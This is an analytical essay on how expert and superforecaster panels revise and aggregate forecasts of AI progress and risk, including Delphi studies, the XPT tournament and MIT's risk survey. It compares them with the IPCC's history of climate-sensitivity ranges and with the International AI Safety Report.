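### Revising too much or too little

After accounting for noise, the harder problem is telling whether a forecaster who moves from 20% to 40% has responded to the news correctly, too strongly or too weakly. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a way to check this without knowing what the news was.

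Their method starts from the rule that a rational forecaster can't predict her next revision, so if her probability is p₁ now and will be p₂ after the next piece of news, the expected value of p₂ is p₁. Her uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero once she knows the answer. It follows that

E[(p₂ − p₁)²] = E[p₂²] − p₁² = p₁(1 − p₁) − E[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When we add up the expected squared revisions until the question resolves, the intermediate terms cancel and only the starting uncertainty is left. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, the expected total is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

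In the simplest case, a forecaster starts at 20% and learns nothing more until the outcome. Four times in five her probability falls to 0%, a squared movement of 0.04, and one time in five it rises to 100%, a squared movement of 0.64. The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Now suppose she receives news halfway through and moves to 50% with a probability of 0.4, or to 0% otherwise. The average squared movement is 0.06 for the first step and 0.10 for the second, which again adds up to 0.16.

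If a forecaster's movement averages much more than this over many questions, she is overreacting or her answers are noisy. If it averages much less, she is underreacting. Someone whose belief stays at 20% but who alternates between writing 15% and 25% adds 0.01 of movement with each switch, so noise alone brings her to the full 0.16 after sixteen switches.

To run the full test, an organiser needs repeated probabilities from the same people for events with fixed dates, and must wait for the outcomes. The test needs many separate events, because even a rational forecaster's movement on a single question may be 0.04 or 0.64, and 264 people following the same news about one question don't provide 264 independent tests. No AI panel has published such data. ESPAI doesn't follow individuals, and the recontacted researchers who gave probabilities gave them for different end dates each time.

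We can partly test the forecasts before anything resolves, because the equation for a single revision doesn't involve the outcome. By the same argument, when a person forecasts an expected level on a scale, the squared change in that level should equal, on average, the fall in the variance of the person's own distribution. LEAP's published figures allow a rough version of this test. Since 26% of participants moved by more than one point, the mean squared change was at least 0.26. The experts' average distribution in 2026 had a variance of about 1.3, part of which was disagreement between them. If the 26% holds for experts, then to pass the test a typical expert would have had to lose at least a sixth of their uncertainty about 2040, measured as variance, in nine months, about a twentieth of the time from the first survey to 2040.

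That seems like too much movement. News important enough to resolve that much uncertainty in nine months would presumably have pushed most people in the same direction, but the large moves were split 15% to 11%. Noisy answers are the likelier explanation, though members may also have overreacted. The Institute could replace this estimate with an exact figure by calculating how much each member's variance fell.

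Economists who study forecasts of inflation and growth use another test, which compares revisions with errors. If F₁ and F₂ are a person's earlier and later forecasts of the same quantity, they fit the line

outcome − F₂ = a + b(F₂ − F₁)

A positive b means that after an upward revision the outcome tends to be higher than the new forecast, so the forecaster revised too little, while a negative b means that she revised too much. Suppose she raises a forecast from 60 to 70 and the outcome is 75. Her error of 5 after a revision of 10 corresponds to b = 0.5 if a is zero, and she made two thirds of the 15-point revision that was needed.

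Forecasts of AI milestones show how this could go wrong. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, and the 2019 respondents moved this to 2024. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone as achieved in March 2020. The forecast moved about ten years earlier when it needed to move about fourteen, which looks like underreaction. But the two forecasts came from different people, and milestones that arrive early are the first to resolve. Analysts who test milestones as they resolve will therefore find too many forecasts that were too late. Questions about a quantity's value on a set date avoid this problem, because they resolve on that date whether progress is fast or slow.

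The test also has to use individual forecasts, because an average can show underreaction even when no expert underreacted. The two experts with separate evidence both moved from 50% to 80%, so their average did too, but the right combined forecast was 94%. Noise in individual answers has the opposite effect. A random upward error makes the revision larger and the outcome lower relative to the forecast, which makes b negative.

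LEAP could supply suitable data if it repeated its short-term questions. In spring 2026, members forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Asking the same members again before the end of the year would show how their forecasts changed after METR's result, and the outcome would be known soon afterwards.

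Another LEAP question would suit Augenblick and Rabin's test. Members gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute closed that survey on June 10. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't settle the question, because the company had already released the models. But it was relevant news, and a second round of answers would show how much each member changed their forecast in response.

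## Panels whose members see each other's reasons

A standing panel such as LEAP relies on events to change its members' minds. Some organisers instead show members one another's answers and arguments, then ask everyone to answer again. If experts disagree because each knows something the others don't, this should bring their answers closer together. The MIT Delphi study and XPT used this method to study AI risk, in very different ways.

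### How a Delphi study works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. It aims to give a group the benefits of discussion without letting its most senior or talkative members dominate. A typical study has five steps:

1. The organisers choose the experts, write the questions and try them out on a few people.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers remove the names and summarise the answers and the reasons.
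4. Each expert reads the summary and keeps or changes the earlier answer.
5. The organisers repeat the exchange until the answers are close together, until they stop changing, or for a number of rounds fixed in advance.

Consensus and stability need separate measures. Organisers usually measure consensus by the interquartile range or the share of answers near the median. They measure stability by how many members changed their answers between rounds, and by how much.

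Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla from the toy panel, whose medians are 2034, 2050 and 2090, see one another's answers. Ana and Carla each move halfway towards Ben, to 2042 and 2070. The interquartile range shrinks from 56 years to 28, while the panel's median stays at 2050.

Ana and Carla may have learned something from each other's reasons, or they may have discovered that they were answering different questions, with Ana thinking only of software and Carla including robots. Or they may have felt uncomfortable at the edge of the group. Anonymity removes the pressure of a senior colleague's opinion, but each member can still see where the majority is. The range can also narrow because members drop out. If Carla left before the second round, the range would run from 2034 to 2050.

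Readers should trust the narrower range more only if the panelists learned from each other, and learning doesn't always narrow the range. Carla's reasons might persuade Ana that she had been far too sure of herself, and Ana might then keep her central date but widen her interval. An organiser could check for conformity by showing a random half of the panel only the numbers and the other half both the numbers and the reasons. If the ranges of both halves narrowed equally, the reasons probably had little to do with the narrowing.

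### What the MIT panel estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the MIT study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 invitations the researchers could track, 163 led to a completed survey. Other experts joined through professional networks or nominated themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that the panel may therefore be more worried about AI than the field is.

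The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years for each risk they said they knew about. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The rubric defined each level in ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

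| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
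| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%. The researchers concede that harms at the same level may not be equally bad. A power failure across several countries counts as catastrophic, and so does a loss of $100 billion, which is much less severe than the end of civilisation.

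The financial threshold can also be read in different ways, because the rubric's table doesn't specify whether to add up losses over the five years. One expert thought it would be hard to keep losses from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. Losses at that rate total $100 billion over five years, so an expert would call them a catastrophe only if they added the years together.

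Another expert asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. Vasco Grilo raised a similar doubt in a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Slattery's announcement of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wondered how much higher the probabilities would be if they covered every cause instead of AI alone. If they would barely rise, he suggested, the experts might be attributing existing dangers to AI because it is becoming part of nearly everything. Asking some of the experts about harm from all causes would have tested this.

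### A bracket around the panel's mean

The risk with the highest severity score was AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design. Saeri and colleagues give its chance of causing a catastrophe as 21.5%, with a 95% range of 16.9% to 26.4%. This range is a bootstrapped confidence interval for the mean, like the thin band around ESPAI's aggregate curve, so it does not imply that nearly all the experts answered between 17% and 26%.

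The interval also shows that the experts disagreed widely. Its half-width of about 4.75 points implies a standard error of about 2.4. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk rated it, their answers had a standard deviation of about 2.4 × √120, or 26 points. A panel in which 90 people answered 7% and 30 answered 65% would fit these figures well. Its mean would be 21.5%, its median 7%, and its interval about 17% to 26%, although nobody's answer would fall inside that interval.

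The real answers were surely less divided than that, but Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophe. In a footnote, they warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that 10% is a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and that small changes to the rubric could push some risks across it. The estimate for false information, for example, is 12.8% with an interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, so sampling error alone could have put it below 10%.

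The results are not always presented with the footnote's caution. In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, which uses the reference level as a threshold. The headline of MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The sentence below it includes the words "experts judged", but not the warning about calibration.

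The researchers warn against combining the 18 figures into a chance of at least one catastrophe, which they didn't ask the panel to estimate. If each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but the risks are probably correlated. A single AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competition between developers.

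The ranking of the risks is weaker than it looks. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the study's online chart, the severity score is the average of the harm levels, numbered 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities. A risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm therefore scores 3, the same as one certain to cause substantial harm. The five highest-scoring risks all fall between 3.44 and 3.49. Dangerous capabilities and false information score only 0.05 apart, although their chances of catastrophe differ by almost nine percentage points.

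Different people also rated different risks, with 34 self-declared experts on environmental harm and 163 on lack of transparency. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The specialists may know something the others missed, or the others may have been thinking of harms that the rubric handled badly.

### What the rounds changed

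Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the answers moved or narrowed between rounds, and their online chart uses only the third round. Readers therefore can't tell from the final figures whether exchanging reasons led to different answers than a single questionnaire would have. The researchers have made the study's data public, so others may be able to work this out.

The form could make opinions look more stable than they were, because the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds to save time. An expert who clicked through without thinking would count as having a stable opinion. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

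Experts may have had fewer chances to reconsider their catastrophe estimates than their other answers after seeing colleagues' views. The published example of feedback on vulnerability, meaning how exposed a group is to each risk, is labelled rounds two and three, while the example for severity is labelled round three only. If those labels reflect the whole procedure, experts saw their colleagues' views on severity just once before giving their final answers.

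In the severity example, which concerns AI systems with goals of their own, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers, 12 written comments and an AI-generated summary of those comments. A summary saves reading time, but everyone sees the same one, so if it misrepresented one side, it could push the whole panel in the same direction.

The comments show that at least some experts read one another's reasons, but they didn't always agree with them. One complained that colleagues were treating users as innocent victims of toxic content when users often provoke it. Another dismissed as wishful thinking the argument that developers are responsible for bias because they choose the training data. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, which more evidence won't settle.

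### Consensus at the ends of a scale

The MIT researchers applied a formal test of consensus only to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, which used five-point scales. At least 90% of the answers had to lie within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to be exactly on it. That share is more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in a supplement. If 55% of a group chose 4 and the rest chose 3 or 5, the group would have reached consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's.

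Saeri and colleagues found that experts agreed most at the extremes. When asked how vulnerable each group is to each risk, experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues take this to mean experts agree on who is highly vulnerable but disagree about the moderate cases.

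Much of the difference could come from the scale's upper limit, which can make the same amount of disagreement look smaller. Suppose the experts' opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and each expert rounds to the nearest available answer. If the curve is centred on 3, about 87% answer 2, 3 or 4, and 38% answer exactly 3, so the item fails both parts of the test. If the curve is centred on 5.5, everyone who would have gone beyond 5 has to answer 5. Then 98% answer 4 or 5, including 84% who answer 5, and the item passes easily.

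The researchers were right not to apply the test to severity, for which experts had spread probabilities across the levels. A single consensus figure would have hidden the disagreement about catastrophe.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

A Delphi panelist can ignore the other panelists' reasons without penalty. The organisers of XPT tried to make it worthwhile for participants to persuade each other. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's biological forecasts, reports that it had 59 questions and that participants typically spent dozens of hours on them.

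Everyone first forecast alone. Next, superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate and another revision. In the last stage, the teams could also read what other teams had written.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. Accuracy on distant questions, such as those about 2100, could not be checked soon enough to award prizes, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast.

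"Catastrophe" in the tournament meant that AI caused the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, a much stricter definition than the MIT study's. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the median answers at the end of the tournament, and the experts in it are the AI specialists.

| Risk from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
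| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups had been about as far apart when they started. The tournament's main report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Ezra Karger and others, 2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". The peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

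The medians suggest that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether there would be an AI catastrophe at all, and had fairly similar views on how likely a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the extinction figure for 2100 by the catastrophe figure gives, very roughly, 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts.

Forecasts also still depended on a question's wording after months of discussion, so readers need to check how a panel defined its terms. By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In an unpaid survey over the following months, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The later question used a more demanding definition, under which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply. More people also answered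 the later question, which may explain part of the difference.

The debates also made the panels less independent of one another. One team supported earlier dates by citing the 2022 ESPAI survey's date of 2059 for HLMI, along with forecasts by the website Metaculus and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. When XPT and ESPAI agree, they shouldn't be counted as separate sources of evidence, because some XPT forecasters had seen ESPAI's answer.

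### Two meanings of catastrophe

The MIT panel's 21.5% is about sixty times the 0.35% that XPT's AI experts gave for 2030, even though XPT covered eight years and the MIT study five. Most of the conditions differed:

| | MIT study | XPT |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | More than 10% of humanity, about 800 million |
| Other ways to qualify | Nine other areas of harm, including financial loss and privacy | None |
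| Published figure | Mean | Median |
| Forecasts made | Late 2025 | 2022, before ChatGPT |
| Prizes for accuracy | None mentioned | Yes, for 2024 and 2030 |

Reporting a mean instead of a median can make a large difference by itself, as the invented panel with a mean of 21.5% and a median of 7% shows. The threshold matters more, because an expert could consistently give a high chance to a $100 billion loss and almost none to 800 million deaths. The 60-fold gap therefore doesn't show that experts became more alarmed between 2022 and 2025.

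Saeri and colleagues consider the comparison difficult for the same reason. They also say their results are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", and refer to a Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak reassurance, because everything from 1% to 100% is within an order of magnitude of 10%.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

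After XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller exercise with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk (Rosenberg et al., *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, 2025). The concerned participants, all experts on the subject, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

The organisers asked the panellists to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. To find out how much a question matters, each panellist estimates the risk twice, once for each possible answer. If the two estimates are nearly the same, the question is not a crux.

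Neither camp moved much towards the other. Resolving one of the best cruxes they found would, in expectation, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. A rational forecaster can't predict her own revision, but she can expect the gap to narrow if she thinks the answer to a crux will surprise the other side.

The camps' forecasts were closer over a much longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned camp 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would have severe negative effects, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This broader question includes outcomes that neither camp would call an existential catastrophe. Still, many sceptics evidently didn't think AI was harmless. They seem to have disagreed with the concerned camp largely about how soon something so extreme could happen.

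### Why debate left the gap open

One explanation is that the sceptics didn't know the arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. But concern could also be what leads people to read about safety. XPT offers a better test. If unfamiliarity had been the main problem, months of argument with AI specialists should have changed the superforecasters' estimates a good deal.

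*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a Harvard audience in March 2026, at an event that was built around a book arguing AI will kill everyone and included a two-sided conversation. The median risk estimate of 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70%. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20% lowered theirs. Attendees may have been trying to please the organisers, but the pattern fits the idea that arguments change people's estimates most the first time they hear them.

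People who have heard the same arguments can still disagree if they started from different world views. Suppose an XPT expert at 12% and a superforecaster at 2.13% learn a fact that is twice as likely to turn up if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Both correctly double their odds, which moves the expert to 21% and the superforecaster to 4%. The gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 17, even though they have the same new evidence.

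The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with the same starting assumptions can't rationally continue to disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. Each side would treat the other's refusal to move as evidence and revise its own estimate. Lasting disagreement on a panel therefore implies that the participants started from different assumptions, or that at least one side doubted the other's judgement.

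The XPT teams' notes support the idea of different starting points. One team attributed its split to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Some members were impressed by the language models of the previous two years, while others remembered 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed. Both groups knew about the models and the failures but disagreed about which history was the better guide, a question no single fact could settle.

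The other explanation is that participants had little to gain by conceding. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A forecaster who is wrong about 2100 will probably never find out. Rewarding participants for predicting other people's forecasts doesn't fix this, because they can predict the other side's answer accurately without adopting it.

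Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for their existing views when embarrassing feedback is far off. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Careful reasoning from a different starting point does not easily explain that overestimate, since someone who has listened to opponents for months ought to know roughly what they think.

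The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who expects dangerous AI around 2050 should give ordinary answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100, whatever the incentives. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts differed most about AI. Weak incentives alone cannot explain this, because participants faced the same incentives on distant questions about nuclear war and pandemics, where the two groups were closer together.

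The most likely explanation combines the two. Different views of history, and of how fast the world can change, would explain why the gap was so wide on AI in particular, and weak incentives would help explain why it persisted. Neither group could point to a better record to persuade the other, since they later proved about equally accurate on the Forecasting Research Institute's 38 resolved questions.

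The tournament's records could help to separate the two explanations, which imply different patterns of movement. If incentives mattered most, the groups should have converged more on the questions about 2024 and 2030, for which accuracy earned prizes, than on the same subjects in 2100. If world views mattered most, the gap should have narrowed little for either period, at least where the near-term question depends on the same assumptions. An organiser could also ask participants to argue the other side's case and have that side judge whether they had understood it. If participants passed and still kept their forecasts, it would be hard to attribute the remaining disagreement to a failure to listen.

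## Assessment reports that keep or change a range

The XPT teams could stop arguing and leave two sets of numbers, but a panel writing an assessment report, which reviews published research for governments, usually has to agree on one text. The panel also starts with the previous report, much as Delphi panelists see the group's last answers. If it repeats the earlier range, readers can't easily tell whether it weighed the evidence again and got the same result or just kept the familiar numbers.

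The best-documented case is climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air, once the oceans had caught up. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council put it at 1.5–4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave the same range in 2013.

### One range, several meanings

| Year | Source | Range | What the range meant |
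|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | National Research Council | 1.5–4.5°C | A "probable error" around a best estimate |
| 1990, 1995 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | A summary of what different models gave |
| 2001 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | "Likely", in the authors' judgement |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5°C | "Likely", a probability above 66% |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | "Likely", as in 2007 |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4°C | "Likely", from several lines of evidence combined |

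The first range came from nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney, who met for five days at Woods Hole and consulted over the following weeks. The more realistic models they reviewed gave between 2°C and 3.5°C. In the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), they called a warming near 3°C the most probable, "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". Their range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C extended half a degree below the model results and a full degree above, and they gave no reason in their summary for those margins.

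In statistics, a probable error gives the interval that has an even chance of containing the true value. If Charney's group used the term in this sense and assumed a bell curve, their range implied a 9% chance that extra carbon dioxide would cool the planet. They can hardly have believed that, since they also wrote that they had found nothing that could make the warming negligible. So even at the start, the range had no clear probability.

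A second panel, under Joseph Smagorinsky, started from the 1979 review and reported in 1982 that no new results required a substantial revision. Smagorinsky wrote in the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) that his panel had found this both reassuring and disappointing. He had sat on the board to which Charney's group reported, so the second review was not entirely independent of the first.

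The IPCC's first two assessments kept the range but lowered the best estimate to 2.5°C. The 2007 assessment raised the lower end to 2°C, returned the best estimate to about 3°C, and gave a probability above 90% that the sensitivity exceeds 1.5°C.

The lower end went back to 1.5°C in 2013, and the authors gave no best estimate. *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather, 2018) traces the change partly to studies based on thermometer records, which often gave values below 2°C. One influential 2013 study had a best estimate of 2°C and a range of 1.2–3.9°C.

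Researchers later found reasons why such studies give estimates that are too low. Some temperature records cover the fast-warming Arctic poorly, and some of the processes that amplify warming have hardly begun. Kate Marvel and colleagues tried the method on simulated histories from climate models whose sensitivity they knew. The method gave an average of 2.3°C when the correct answer was 3.1°C. The IPCC had responded to new evidence in 2013, but some of that evidence was probably biased.

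In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range (at least 90% probability) of 2–5°C. The likely range was half as wide as in 2013.

### The range as an anchor

Jeroen van der Sluijs and three colleagues examined the first two decades of this history in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998). They argued that the numbers stayed the same while climate science, and the meaning scientists gave the numbers, changed a great deal. In their view, the range worked as an "anchoring device", which held together groups that would otherwise have had little common ground.

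Lahn's *Boundary Objects* retells the argument. Modellers first used climate sensitivity, the amount a model warms when its carbon dioxide is doubled, to compare their models. When they had to explain their results to governments, the same figure became shorthand for how much warming to expect. In 1995 Bert Bolin, one of Charney's nine panelists and by then chair of the IPCC, presented the range to the first UN climate conference in Berlin as a key message from scientists.

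Modellers could still treat the range as a spread of model results while negotiators treated it as a fact about the planet, and the two groups could work together without settling the difference. Sociologists call something that different groups can share in this way a boundary object. The arrangement also changed the science, because governments now wanted a better estimate of the planet's actual sensitivity and researchers tried to produce one.

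If we describe the uncertainty with a bell curve centred on 3°C, the change in meaning would have reduced it by nearly 30% without moving either end of the range. The standard deviation is 2.2°C if 1.5–4.5°C holds half of the probability, as a probable error implies, and 1.6°C if it holds 66%.

A familiar number can influence survey respondents as well as committees. This may be why the median survey estimate for AI risk stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, although rounding could also explain it.

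### Evidence that would not narrow the range

The rival explanation is that the range stayed wide because the evidence did not justify narrowing it. In *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth’s temperature to radiation changes*, Knutti and Hegerl (2008) ask whether scientists are "just anchored on a consensus range", and base their answer mostly on physics.

Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and there are other feedbacks of this kind. If f is the combined strength of the feedbacks, the sensitivity S is

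S = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

A feedback f of 0.5 gives a sensitivity S of 2.4°C, 0.65 gives 3.4°C and 0.8 gives 6°C. Each step raises f by 0.15, but the second raises S by more than twice as much. Even symmetrical uncertainty about f therefore produces a long tail of high sensitivities. In an example with typical values from climate models, Knutti and Hegerl found that lowering the 95th percentile of S from 8.5°C to 6°C would require cutting the uncertainty in f by about 30%.

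The observed warming didn't settle the value of climate sensitivity either. Burning fossil fuels also releases aerosols, fine particles that on the whole cool the planet by an uncertain amount. If they have hidden much of the warming, the sensitivity must be high. Knutti and Hegerl ran one model twice, once with a sensitivity of 2°C and strong overall heating, and once with 6°C and weak heating. The two runs matched the twentieth-century record about equally well.

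Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, gave Hausfather a different explanation. He said the 1979 estimate of the uncertainty was "way, way too small", given how little Charney's group knew. On this view, scientists learned a lot about the climate but also discovered how much they had been leaving out, and the effects on the range roughly cancelled. A range that reflected what the group knew in 1979 would have started wider and narrowed over the decades.

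### Telling an anchor from stubborn evidence

The physics implies that the low end should be easier to pin down than the high end. This fits the history, since the lower end moved in 2007 and again in 2013, both times after new research, while the upper end stayed at 4.5°C until 2021. According to Knutti and Hegerl, most of the early climate models from the 1960s onwards already gave values between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and a report from 1979 cannot have influenced the models built before it.

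But the physics explains only why the range stayed wide, not why its upper end stayed at exactly 4.5°C for more than thirty years, when many studies could not rule out 6°C or more. Authors who recalculated it each time from a changing set of studies would probably have reached 5°C or 4°C at least once, though rounding to half a degree would hide smaller changes. It would also be a coincidence if the same two numbers were right for a probable error, a summary of models and a 66% probability. The most reasonable reading is that habit helped keep the ends of the range where they were, while the evidence kept it wide.

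Researchers could test for anchoring directly by giving two groups of scientists the same studies and showing the earlier range to only one group. If the other group gave a noticeably different range, the earlier range was anchoring the estimates of those who saw it. Statisticians could also estimate climate sensitivity from only the studies available in 1979, then from those available in 1990, and so on. If the calculated range stayed close to 1.5–4.5°C, the evidence would be enough to explain why the published range persisted. If Dessler is right, the calculated range would start much wider and narrow over time.

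Neither test would be perfect. It would be hard to find a climate scientist who had never seen the range. The studies may also lean towards it, since a modeller who gets 3°C has less reason to look for mistakes than one who gets 8°C.

### How separate lines of evidence narrowed it

In 2020 a large group of researchers finished a project that combined three lines of evidence: physical processes such as cloud formation, the temperature record, and the climates of the distant past. They put the likely range at 2.6–4.1°C. Hausfather reports that the range widened only to 2.3–4.5°C when they left out any one line of evidence.

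The usual method for such a combination starts with a prior, P(S), which gives the probability of each sensitivity before looking at the evidence. Each line of evidence then has a likelihood, L(S), which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the sensitivity were S. If the lines are independent,

P(S | all the evidence) ∝ P(S) × L₁(S) × L₂(S) × L₃(S)

This is the earlier rule for experts with separate evidence, applied to a range of values instead of a yes-or-no question. Suppose the only possible values are 2°C, 3°C and 4.5°C, and all are equally likely at first. A line of evidence that is twice as probable under 3°C as under either of the others raises the probability of 3°C to 50%. Three independent lines of the same strength raise it to 80%, because their likelihoods multiply to 1 : 8 : 1. If a committee instead stretches its range to cover every credible study, new evidence can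 widen the range but never narrow it.

Knutti and Hegerl had warned in 2008 that overlaps between the lines, and uncertainties that researchers had overlooked, could make combined estimates too confident.

They also warned about the choice of prior. Treating every sensitivity (S) from 1°C to 10°C as equally likely gives a 61% chance of more than 4.5°C before any evidence is considered. Treating every value of 1/S over the same span as equally likely, which is neutral about the feedbacks, gives 14%. Both priors seem to assume nothing, but when the evidence is weak, much of the difference between them remains in the final range.

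An explicit model still depends on these judgements, but others can change them and see how the result changes, whereas nobody can rerun a committee's discussion with one line of evidence removed.

The method also needed better evidence. If one line of evidence points to 2°C and another to 4°C, multiplying them can produce a confident answer of 3°C that neither supports. By 2020 researchers could explain why the temperature record gave low values, so the lines conflicted less. The IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* also reports that accounts of the heat entering and leaving the planet balance better than they did in 2013.

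About 35% of the newest climate models had a sensitivity above 4.5°C. If the IPCC had still set its range by summarizing model results, it would have had to raise the upper end in 2021. Instead it lowered the upper end to 4°C, because it no longer used these models' sensitivities directly as evidence.

The narrower range lies inside the old one, so the two are consistent, but this doesn't show that either is well calibrated. Nobody has observed the true value, and the climate would take decades to centuries to settle after a doubling.

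### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, is the nearest thing to an IPCC assessment for AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. He and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025, two short updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026.

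The interim version and the 2025 edition make almost the same statement about the pace of progress: experts variously think that AI's abilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The first of the two updates describes large gains in mathematics, coding and science, which came mostly from new training techniques and from letting models compute for longer before answering. The 2026 edition considers it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply, for example if AI systems speed up AI research.

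The treatment of risk has a similar history. Every edition sorts the main risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, but the evidence under these headings has changed. By late 2025, for instance, several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The statement on losing control of AI has changed less. The 2025 edition reported that some experts find it implausible, some find it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. The edition a year later still described experts as divided.

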